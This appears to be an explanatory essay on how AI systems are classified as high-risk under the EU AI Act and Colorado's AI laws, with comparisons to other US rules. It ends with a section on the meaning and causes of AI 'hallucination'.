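The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026). Even the final version will not be binding, but national authorities are likely to use it as a starting point.

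For the uses in Annex III, the European Commission considers a system's intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether it is high-risk. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification, though it can help show that the software's own task is minor. The system's performance doesn't affect the classification either, because the provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market.

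The intended purpose is whatever the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Companies that sell general-purpose systems may be tempted to write "not for hiring" in the terms of service and keep selling to recruiters, but the European Commission says such a clause isn't enough if the company's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. A system is also high-risk if the company presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding the listed uses.

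The rules for products are closer to engineering. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product that EU law requires an independent body to assess before sale, or a safety component of such a product. A component can qualify because it is meant to prevent harm or because its failure would endanger someone. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving energy isn't a safety function, but the software is a safety component if a fault in it could cause carbon monoxide to form. AI that only schedules the heating isn't a safety component, since the worst outcome of a fault is a cold house or a high bill.

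For the gas appliance, the provider has to consider how the software could fail and whether the danger is more than theoretical. It doesn't have to estimate how often the failure would happen or how many people it would hurt. Because of the condition about independent assessment, the AI Act also relies on the risk rankings in older product laws.

The Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component" and also excluded products that need an independent assessment solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), seems to leave a gap between two provisions. The definition of a safety component still includes components whose failure endangers property, but a feature that serves only convenience now counts as one only if its failure would endanger health and safety. A convenience feature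 whose failure could flood an empty house may therefore no longer count.

Under the Omnibus, the Act also no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission will put the requirements for high-risk AI in machines into separate rules by August 2028, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

### Four ways out of the list

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it meets any one of four conditions. The draft guidelines illustrate each of them.

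| Condition | Probably exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the information used to decide |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing officials' completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Using past decisions to propose a new assessment |
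| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

All four conditions describe the software's task. Interpreters disagree about whether the provider must also consider how much harm the software could do. Under the opening words of Article 6(3), a listed system isn't high-risk if it poses no "significant risk of harm". The European Commission treats the four conditions as a complete test, with no separate assessment of harm, although it wants them read narrowly and in light of the rule that the system must not materially influence the decision. The law firm Paul, Weiss treats the absence of significant risk as an additional requirement. Gasiola and colleagues think the provider has to assess the risk of the specific application, with the four conditions serving as indications that the risk is low.

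Suppose a visa office uses software that finds incomplete forms and begins the process of returning them. It handles 100,000 applications a year and wrongly returns 2%, so 2,000 people have to reapply and some miss the start of a job. The draft guidelines give a very similar form-checker as an example of a narrow procedural task. The provider could probably claim the exemption under the Commission's reading without counting the people it delays, but under either of the other readings it would have to explain why 2,000 delays a year were not a significant risk.

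The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, however little harm the system does. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone's performance, reliability, health, behaviour or similar characteristics. Much of the software that scores job applicants or borrowers does this. The draft guidelines also apply the rule to software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions, if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in the process. Simply sorting people by age or height doesn't necessarily count as profiling.

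A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. Under the draft guidelines, the assessment should describe the intended purpose, the listed use, the condition that applies, and why the system doesn't profile anyone. A provider could describe all four without estimating the probability or severity of harm.

The Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty for exempt systems. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and Parliament and the Council kept a simplified version in the Omnibus, as Paul, Weiss reports. National authorities can overrule a provider's assessment, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine it if it misclassified its system to avoid them.

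### A college and a running coach

Two invented systems show how far the legal category can depart from the engineering one. A vocational college uses software to rank 400 applicants a year for a popular course. The software wrongly rejects four of them, who have to wait three months for the next course. A company sells an app that writes training plans for a million runners. The plans increase the distance too quickly for some runners, which gives one in a thousand a stress fracture each year. To compare the two, assume the wait costs an applicant €500 and a fracture costs a runner €5,000.

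| | College software | Running coach |
|---|---|---|
| People affected each year | 400 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of harm to each person | 1% | 0.1% |
| Cost of the harm | €500 | €5,000 |
| Expected harm per person | €5 | €5 |
| Expected harm per year | €2,000 | €5,000,000 |
| Class under the AI Act | High-risk | Not high-risk |

The expected harm to each person is the same, but in total the running coach does 2,500 times as much harm as the college's software. The typical injury from the running coach is also more severe, and Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies an approach that puts severity first. The college's software would be the greater risk only if each wrong rejection were valued at more than €1.25 million.

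The college's software is high-risk because Annex III lists admission to vocational training. The exemption doesn't apply, since ranking applicants by their suitability is profiling. Annex III doesn't list the running coach's use, and the coach isn't a medical device as long as the company sells it for fitness rather than a medical purpose. Consumer and product liability law still apply to it, but the 1,000 fractures a year don't make it high-risk under the AI Act.

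The provider of the college's software must then assess risk as the engineer does. Article 9 requires a risk management system for every high-risk system, so the provider must identify, estimate and evaluate the risks and test the software against thresholds set in advance. The app injures a thousand people and the college's software delays four, but the Act requires a risk estimate only for the software.

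The Commission couldn't easily correct this. It can add a use to Annex III if the use is at least as risky as those already listed, judged by criteria such as how many people a system could harm and whether the harm is reversible. But the new use has to fall within one of the eight existing areas, and fitness isn't one of them, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.

### How many real systems are hard to classify

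Real systems can be harder to classify than invented examples. In 2023 the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies under the draft Act. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and it couldn't tell for the remaining 40%. The share of high-risk systems in that sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The study predates both the final text and the draft guidelines, which might settle some of the unclear cases, but the exemption has since given providers more grounds to dispute whether a system is high-risk.

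Companies also have to classify their systems without a research team. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) studies how practitioners apply the scheme and says no earlier empirical work had done so, particularly among people without legal training.

Software might help classify AI systems under the Act. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested how well an AI system could sort generated scenarios into the Act's risk levels. The system identified 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of those it labelled high-risk were correct. It was worse at telling limited risk from minimal risk, categories the Act defines less clearly. Real products are likely to be harder to classify, because their sales brochures may not state their purpose as plainly as the generated scenarios do.

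### Whether measuring would be better

A list still has practical advantages. A provider can use its own documents to classify a system before anyone has used it, when there is no harm to measure. An official can check the result by reading the same documents, which comes close to what Sun and colleagues mean by an administrable definition. The European Commission says the classification will be the same in every member state and will avoid an unnecessary burden for most AI systems.

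A list of uses includes some harmless systems and leaves out some dangerous ones. Smuha and Yeung complain that the 2021 draft omitted highly problematic applications. Tobias Mahler, in the volume edited by Raue and colleagues, argues that the Act deals with risk through a patchwork of legislative strategies rather than a single method, and that these strategies use the concept in different and sometimes inconsistent ways. He still accepts that the Act genuinely relies on risk.

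Companies can also exploit a list by how they describe their products. A firm might split its hiring software into a tool that extracts data and another that sorts the results, and call each one procedural. The draft guidelines would treat the two as one system if together they materially influence a decision, but that helps only if an authority notices. Authorities can use the database to find exempt systems to inspect, but a provider that decides its software has no listed use doesn't have to register it.

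Measurement would be at least as easy to exploit if companies did the measuring. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and expect it to lead to systems being classified too low. A company could do it by choosing to report the event that makes the risk look lowest. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a weather forecast, where a 40% chance of rain can mean several different things. The college's supplier would presumably advertise the 1% chance that any one applicant is wrongly rejected, and that figure could be accurate. But if the applicants' chances are independent, the college has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰) of wrongly rejecting at least one of its 400 applicants.

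On balance, the list is the safer way to decide who has to comply, as long as providers classify their own systems. A legislature can see that a use is missing and add it, whereas an authority would need a company's data and methods to discover that the company had underestimated a system's risk. But the list has to be kept up to date, and the limit on adding new areas makes that harder.

### Why harm to rights resists a number

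The AI Act covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. For health and safety, engineers have decades of accident records and some agreement on what counts as severe. The fundamental rights include human dignity, freedom of expression, data protection and a fair trial. Harms to these rights have no common unit, so nobody can say how many wrongful college rejections equal one unfair trial. Several legal scholars whom Gasiola and colleagues cite, including Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, question whether measuring the value of a fundamental right makes sense at all.

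The probability is no easier to estimate. An engineer can count fractures without a judge, but whether someone has violated a right often depends on whether they had a good enough reason for what they did. For example, the Act bans software that infers employees' emotions at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. Because the difference lies in the employer's purpose, the same camera and model could produce the same output in both cases, and no amount of testing would show which was unlawful.

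Some interferences with rights are also certain, so estimating their probability adds nothing. A face recognition system in a public square scans everyone who walks past. The European Commission says it treats such systems as high-risk partly because they make people feel watched, which has a chilling effect on free expression and assembly. Making the system more accurate would reduce misidentifications but not the feeling of being watched.

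Comparing results for women and men can reveal discrimination, but it can't determine how large a difference is unacceptable.

### Proportionality and reasonable risk

Gasiola and colleagues propose using proportionality to supply it. Courts already use proportionality to decide whether restricting a right is justified. Their first step is to weigh the possible harm to people's rights against the system's legitimate purpose, which gives the risk the system would pose without regulation. The second is to weigh the reduction in risk that a rule would achieve against its burden on companies and regulators. The result may be to ban the system, impose duties on it or leave it alone. They think measurements can inform both steps, but they accept that the choice of method is political.

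Article 9 raises the same problem for systems already classified as high-risk, because it requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level without defining that level. Some legal scholars would borrow a principle from British safety law, which requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". An employer must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent.

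The principle works well for the college if the harm is only a delay. Suppose the software rejects 40 applicants, four of them wrongly. Rereading all 40 files takes ten hours and costs €300. If the reader catches three of the four mistakes, the college prevents €1,500 of harm, so it should pay for the rereading. A better model that would prevent the last mistake might cost another €50,000 a year, 100 times the €500 of harm from that mistake, so the college could reasonably decline to buy it. Article 9 may be stricter than this, since it requires providers to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible" and doesn't mention cost there.

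The calculation doesn't work if the four applicants all belong to the same ethnic minority, because the €500 that each of them lost would then hardly matter. If the software marked them down because of their ethnic origin, the college can't defend the result by showing that a better model was too expensive. If the software relied on something apparently neutral, such as their postcodes, a court would consider whether the college had a legitimate aim and whether the software was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

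## What replaced "high risk" in American law?

Colorado's first AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, dealt with the kind of harm the college's software might do. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024. It aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", in which an AI system unlawfully disadvantages people because of their race, sex, age or a similar characteristic. The law made Colorado the first US state with a comprehensive AI law, according to Boudjalis in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*.

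Colorado's law used the European term "high-risk" but defined it differently. A system was high-risk if it made, or was "a substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision, which included decisions about jobs, loans, housing and health care. As in the EU, nobody had to estimate the probability or severity of harm. A European provider can classify its system from its own documents, but in Colorado the classification depended on the system's role in decisions once somebody used it.

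Colorado's law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Most deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, for which they could follow NIST's framework, and assess each system's impact every year. A company that took the required steps was presumed to have used reasonable care. Edelman found that American judges gradually came to treat procedures as evidence of fairness, an inference Colorado wrote into its statute from the start.

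### Two years without taking effect

Polis signed the bill with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. They couldn't agree on changes, and in a special session in August 2025 they only delayed it to 30 June 2026.

The federal government also opposed the law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He singled out Colorado's in the order, claiming it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

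*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI developer xAI sued Colorado in April 2026. xAI argued that the law violated its freedom of speech. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because, it said, companies had to guard against unintended differences between groups, while efforts to increase diversity were exempt. The court suspended enforcement without ruling on either argument.

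Meanwhile, a working group that Polis convened wrote a replacement, known as the KILO draft. Boudjalis describes it as a shift from prescriptive governance requirements to disclosure and transparency. Senate Bill 26-189 kept the draft's central test. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the bill was introduced on 1 May and won final passage on 12 May, by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Polis signed it on 14 May.

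The state also now has a new name for the old law. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) calls the 2024 law the "Anti-Discrimination in AI Act" and its successor the "Automated Decision-Making Technology Act", or ADMT Act. The successor's name identifies a technology rather than a harm.

### The two statutes side by side

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
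|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | A high-risk AI system makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | ADMT materially influences a consequential decision |
| Care to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk-management programme | Required of most deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Every year, and after a substantial change to the system | None |
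| Telling the Attorney General about discrimination | Within 90 days of discovering it | None |
| Notice that software is involved | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | The principal reasons and the system's contribution | A plain-language account of the decision and the software's role |
| Correcting personal data | Yes | Yes, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
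| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | Meaningful human review, if commercially reasonable |
| Private lawsuits under the act | No | No |

Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists the duty of care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments among the most controversial parts of the 2024 law. The replacement law drops all three. The rights that remain mostly help one person at a time, after a decision has gone against them.

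Suppose an employer's software rejects twice as many women as men with the same qualifications. The 2024 law would have required the employer to check for this in its yearly assessment, and the Attorney General could have acted if it didn't. Under the ADMT Act, the employer complies if it sends the required notices and handles requests properly. It may still be violating Colorado's older anti-discrimination law, and compliance with the new act is no defence. But someone has to notice the pattern first, and an applicant can't see it from the explanation of her own rejection.

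The new act does help with such discrimination cases in one respect, by requiring courts to assign the developer and the deployer each their share of the fault. A contract that shifts a company's own share onto the other party is void, so a software vendor can't use its terms of sale to make employers pay for its mistakes. The developer is liable only if the employer used the software as intended or as the developer had marketed or configured it.

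The act is also broader in one way than the 2024 law, which covered only artificial intelligence. ADMT is any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. A lender's weighted sum of four factors is ADMT even if nobody would call it AI. The legislature excluded calculators, and also spreadsheets that require human analysis and don't use machine learning.

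### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Because the act defines the technology so broadly, the words "materially influence" are the main limit on its scope. To meet that standard, the output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a trivial one, and it must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how the decision is made.

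Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* explains why this test is stricter than the 2024 one. A "substantial factor" only had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering it, whereas now the output must actually affect the outcome. Suppose an employer rejects a nurse because she has no licence, and its software has also given her a low score. The 2024 law might have covered this decision because the score could have altered it. The nurse probably has no rights under the new test because the score didn't affect the outcome.

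An investigator could establish from the employer's hiring procedure that a score is capable of altering decisions. To establish that the score affected a particular decision, the investigator needs to know what would have happened without it, and usually only the employer has evidence of that.

The statute is also unclear about whether the software has to change the decision itself or only how someone makes it. "Affects the outcome" suggests that the applicant would have gotten a different result without the software. But the list that follows includes scoring and ranking, and ends with altering "how" someone makes the decision. Under that wording, a score that an interviewer takes seriously might be enough, even if the applicant would have been rejected anyway.

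### Two meanings of a trivial factor

The legislature let the Attorney General clarify the phrase. In August, the Colorado Department of Law offered two standards in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) and asked which to adopt.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An output is de minimis if | Its impact on the outcome is only trifling, trivial or incidental | It isn't a substantial factor in the decision |
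| If other factors mattered more | The output can still count | The output may be de minimis if independent factors played a significantly larger role |
| Evidence that can help a company show the output was de minimis | The decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output, never saw it, or decided against it | A decision-maker with authority and knowledge of the subject independently reviewed substantial other information, and the outcome fits that information |

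The difference matters when people and software share a decision. Suppose an employer weights the interview score at 70% and the software score at 30%, and the pass mark is 55. If an applicant gets 50 in the interview and 20 from the software, her total is 35 + 6 = 41 and the employer rejects her. If the software had given her 70, her total would have been 35 + 21 = 56 and she would have passed.

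Under Standard 1, the applicant has rights because the software's score affected the outcome and its 30% weight isn't trifling. Under Standard 2, the employer can argue that the software was a de minimis factor because the interview counted for more than twice as much. It can also argue that the rejection fits the other evidence, since the interview score of 50 was below the pass mark by itself. If the Attorney General accepted these arguments, the applicant would have no right to an explanation or a review of the score that lost her the job.

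Standard 2 also reuses the 2024 statute's term "substantial factor", but with nearly the opposite effect. The statute applied the term to outputs that merely assisted a decision and could make a difference to it, while Standard 2 excludes even outputs that did make a difference if something else mattered much more.

Business groups preferred Standard 2. The lenders' association AFSA (2026) said that Standard 1 would treat nearly every model output in a credit decision as material, even where independent factors drove the result. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, wanted a stronger Standard 2 and a test based on human involvement. It also asked the department to recognise that software doesn't materially influence a decision when it only picks out cases for a person to review. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) had complained in July that "non-de minimis" was a much lower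 threshold than California's. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) judged that Standard 2 would make it easier for companies to stay outside the act.

The department adopted Standard 2 in its interim draft of 6 October, according to Crenshaw, who supported the choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce.

### Correlation and causation

Both standards included the same presumption, and the interim draft kept it. Software is presumed to have materially influenced a decision, unless the company shows otherwise, if three things are true: its output was about the person concerned, the decision-maker reviewed that output or it screened what the decision-maker saw, and the output was consistent with the outcome. Fisher Phillips notes that a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top of it would trigger the presumption.

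Crenshaw objected that this "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the software, and the more accurate the software, the more often that will happen. He argued that the presumption therefore penalises accuracy and gives companies less reason to pay for human review.

He is right that agreement proves little. If a recruiter rejects 90% of applicants and the software independently gives low scores to 90%, the software will agree with 90% of the recruiter's rejections by chance. If the recruiter saw the scores, the presumption would cover every rejection where the two agreed.

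But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence. An applicant can find out that the software scored her low and that the employer rejected her, but not what the recruiter would have done without the score. The employer can find out by asking recruiters to write down their view before they see the score. A recruiter who wrote "reject" and didn't change it afterwards wasn't influenced by the score. Standard 1 named this kind of record as evidence. Standard 2 didn't, although the interim draft accepts "other contemporaneous evidence".

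None of the proposals required it, but an employer could also measure the score's influence across many decisions by hiding it from recruiters for a random half of the applicants. If recruiters agree with the software 96% of the time when they see its score and 85% of the time when they don't, the score changes at least 11 decisions in every 100. The test couldn't settle an individual case, because it wouldn't identify which applicants the score affected, but it would show whether the company's claim of independent judgement was plausible.

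Crenshaw's alternative has a similar weakness. He wanted to delete the condition about agreement and ask instead whether the reviewer had authority, understood the subject, independently reviewed relevant information and could reject the result. A reviewer can meet all these conditions and still follow the software, as radiologists in the mammography experiment often did when its suggestions were wrong. Neither agreement with the output nor access to other information proves whether the output affected the decision.

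The August draft included an example that fits poorly with Crenshaw's approach. In it, an employer's software recommends against promoting a developer, and two people review the recommendation. The Colorado Department of Law treated this as covered and required the employer to send a disclosure. In his October letter, Crenshaw asked the department to remove or revise examples that were inconsistent with the grounds for rebutting the presumption.

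The final rules Staney described keep a presumption that companies can rebut, for example with an independent review that took as long as it reasonably needed. The time condition makes the rebuttal harder to fake, since a log can record that a reviewer had a file open for only ten seconds.

### What consumer groups wanted

Consumer groups had thought that even the 2024 law was too weak. Consumer Reports called on legislators to strengthen it before it took effect, and joined other organisations in listing provisions that legislators should keep.

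After the repeal, these groups tried to use the Attorney General's rulemaking to recover some of what they had lost. In July 2026, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for rules that would require risk assessments before companies use ADMT, broaden "consequential decision" and clarify the limits on companies' right to correct violations before the state takes action. The request for risk assessments had little chance, because the Attorney General may "implement and clarify" the act, and a rule restoring a duty the legislature had just removed would be hard to defend.

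At the October hearing, EPIC counsel Kara Williams said that many of the draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility for harm. The business groups feared that the draft would cover human decisions that happened to match a score, while the consumer groups feared that companies would present automated decisions as human ones.

Companies have only a limited right to correct violations. The Attorney General must give a company 60 days to do so only if a correction seems possible, and needn't give them to a company that violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. The right expires in 2030. From January 2028, the Attorney General must also report publicly each year how many companies received this chance and how many failed to use it.

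### What Colorado's trigger leaves out

Colorado's test depends on influence, but the legislature excluded some influential software by category. Advertising is not a consequential decision under the act, so the act doesn't cover an advertising system that shows a job vacancy mainly to men, even though women who never see the vacancy can't apply. The act also excludes technology used for fraud prevention, even if a false alarm stops someone from opening a bank account. The new list of covered decisions omits legal services, which were on the 2024 list.

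Hospitals and other organisations covered by federal health privacy law are mostly exempt, except as employers. They need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technology, with some further disclosures if they use it to decide who gets financial assistance. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as complying with the act in their insurance business.

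A general-purpose chatbot is exempt if its terms of use prohibit using it for consequential decisions and nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for that use. The prohibition alone isn't enough, which is also true under the European Commission's draft guidelines. Crenshaw asked for a rule that would let a developer keep the exemption when a customer configures the chatbot for hiring and the developer didn't intend that use.

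The exclusion for tools that only summarise, organise or translate information may matter most as language models take over more office work. The proposed rules narrowed it slightly by defining an "inference" as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. A model that summarises a CV and adds that the applicant has "limited leadership experience" has arguably produced an inference, so the act may apply. But if the model leaves out the two years in which the applicant ran a department, the summary contains no opinion. The recruiter may reject the applicant because of the omission, and the employer would have a good argument that the act doesn't apply.

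### Other American triggers

Other lawmakers and agencies chose different triggers. The last column shows how each one applies to the applicant who scored 50 in the interview and 20 from the software.

| Law or policy | Trigger | What stays outside | The applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's HB 2094 (vetoed in 2025) | AI specifically intended to make a consequential decision autonomously, or to be a substantial factor in one | A general chatbot that a recruiter uses to rank people on their own initiative | Probably covered, if the developer made the software for hiring |
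| Texas (in force since January 2026) | Intent to discriminate unlawfully, or another banned purpose | Software that disadvantages a group by accident | Not covered without proof of intent |
| Connecticut's layoff disclosure (since October 2026) | A layoff that requires formal notice | Hiring, and layoffs too small to require notice | Not covered by this rule |
| California's ADMT rules (from January 2027) | Software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Decisions with a qualified and involved reviewer | Probably not covered, if the interviewer also analysed the software's score |
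| Federal agencies' "high-impact" AI (since 2025) | Output that is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Output that plays a minor part, and all private companies | Probably not covered, even if the employer were an agency |

Virginia's legislature passed a bill close to Colorado's first law but added the words "specifically intended". This would have made the developer's purpose matter, as it does in the EU, while keeping Colorado's test of the output's role. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill in March 2025, saying it would burden businesses, especially start-ups.

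Texas also started with a bill on high-risk systems and then dropped the term. Its 2025 law bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and specifies that unequal results alone aren't enough to prove intent. An auditor who finds that software rejects twice as many women as men has measured a property of the software, but a violation depends on the intent of the people who built or used it. Without other evidence of that intent, such as an incriminating email, the auditor's finding may not be enough to establish a violation.

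Connecticut's 2026 law includes a more limited disclosure requirement. Mills reports that employers must say in their layoff notices whether the layoffs involved AI. The notices provide information about AI's effect on jobs without anyone having to classify a system, though this depends on employers being candid about their reasons. In his September letter, Crenshaw also described Connecticut's definitions for automated decisions as narrower than Colorado's.

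California's trigger excludes some companies as well as some decisions. According to Zweifel-Keegan, California covers a business only if it has annual revenue of about $28 million or more, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado has no such threshold and includes nonprofits. A small landlord who uses tenant-screening software could therefore have duties under Colorado's law but not under California's.

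The federal government changed its terms but kept the duties that Colorado repealed. In March 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to take precautions with "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. In April 2025, under President Trump, it replaced both terms with "high-impact" AI. The test stayed much the same, since all three terms cover AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a significant decision or action.

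The 2025 memorandum dropped separate requirements to mitigate algorithmic discrimination, to notify people harmed by a decision and to let them opt out where practicable. But agencies still have to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. If a system doesn't meet these requirements and has no waiver, the agency must stop using it. A federal agency that screens applicants with high-impact software therefore has to complete an impact assessment, while a private employer in Colorado that buys the same software does not.

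## Is a hallucination an inaccuracy, a defect or misconduct?

Colorado's ADMT Act applies to software that influences a decision about someone, whether or not the software's output is true. Judges, privacy regulators and legislators have mostly dealt with false output, which engineers call hallucination, through other rules that each group already had or wanted. They disagree about who should be held responsible for it.

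### From a technique to a fault

In computer vision, "hallucinating" used to mean deliberately adding detail to an image. *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) described an algorithm for enlarging the tiny faces in surveillance footage. It compared each part of a blurred face with the same part of the faces in a training set, found the closest match and used its fine detail. A face of 24 by 32 pixels became one of 96 by 128, and the added pixels were "in effect, hallucinated". For faces, the result was closer to the original photograph than ordinary interpolation could get, but for outdoor scenes and other pictures, the algorithm did worse than interpolation.

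Baker and Kanade acknowledged that the enlargement added no new information, but thought it would help human viewers by making them "much more confident" about whether they had seen the person before. A chatbot's invented details can also make readers more confident without adding any evidence. In *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (2002), Baker and Kanade offered "recogstruction" as an alternative to "hallucination", but the name didn't catch on.

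Machine translation researchers gave "hallucination" its negative sense in the late 2010s, when they used it for fluent sentences that had little to do with the text being translated. Joshua Maynez and colleagues at Google studied summaries of news articles in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresented the article and extrinsic if it added something the article didn't support. Human readers found at least one kind in more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries. Extrinsic hallucinations could be true, but over 90% were false.

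The meaning of "hallucination" changed among researchers before lawyers took up the word. Chatbots usually answer without a source text, so the word came to mean something false. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm". The technical terms changed as well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls a hallucination extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality, so a true addition to a summary no longer counts.

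### One summary, two kinds of error

Output is unfaithful if its source doesn't support it, and non-factual if it is false. Suppose a model summarises a newspaper article that says closing a library will save $2 million a year, but the reporter misread the city budget, which gives a figure of $1.2 million.

| Sentence in the summary | Does the article support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close the library | Yes | Yes |
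| The closure will save $2 million a year | Yes | No |
| The library opened in 1931 | No | Yes |
| The mayor opposed the closure | No | No |

Someone measuring faithfulness would find errors in the third and fourth sentences, while someone measuring factuality would find them in the second and fourth. Faithfulness can be checked using only the article and the summary, but somebody has to find the budget to check factuality.

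A hallucination rate means little unless its publisher explains what counts as a hallucination. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model hallucinated on 33% of a set of questions about people. The AI company Vectara, which tests whether summaries stick to their source, measured a rate of 6.8% for the same model. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), reported that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering. Magesh's team counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. Developers have since replaced the models behind all these figures.

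### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace hallucination to both stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Even if that text contained no errors, the model would still produce some, because generating a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one.

To show this, they turn the model into a classifier. It labels a statement valid if the model gives that statement a probability above a set threshold, and they test it on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. If the classifier mislabels a share *m* of them, then

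share of the model's output that is wrong ≥ 2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training data around the threshold. The last two terms are often small. A birthday has 364 wrong answers for each right one, and the first stage of training tends to push δ towards zero. So a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will often state false ones.

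Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by seeing it in the training data. If many birthdays appear there only once, many others probably don't appear at all. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

Developers could use the second stage to teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But they compare models on benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", so guessing can only improve a model's score. OpenAI's figures for two of its 2025 models on a hard factual quiz show the effect.

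| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| No answer | 1 | 52 |
| Score if only right answers count | 24 | 22 |
| Score if each wrong answer costs a point | −51 | −4 |

The model that made nearly three times as many errors ranks higher under the usual scoring. Kalai and colleagues propose that each benchmark's instructions set a confidence level *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability *p*, answering then earns it *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. When *t* is 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, as in the last row of the table.

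"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucination is avoidable, contrary to the common view. A system could answer from a fixed database and otherwise respond "I don't know". Such a system would be much less useful, but the fact that it could be built matters for liability, because it means that the number of false answers depends partly on a developer's choices.

### NIST prefers "confabulation"

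NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a supplement on generative AI numbered NIST AI 600-1, defines confabulation as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. A longer description adds output that diverges from the prompt or other input, or contradicts the system's earlier statements. Together these passages cover false and unfaithful output, so they probably include all three faulty sentences about the library. NIST also notes that invention can be desirable in images, audio and video, and Baker and Kanade used "hallucinate" in this favorable sense.

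NIST explains in a footnote that it chose "confabulation" because some commenters had objected that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software, which NIST lists as a risk in itself. But "confabulation" also comes from the study of human minds. Doctors use it for patients who fill gaps in their memory with events that never happened. Unlike "hallucination", it at least doesn't imply that a model perceives anything.

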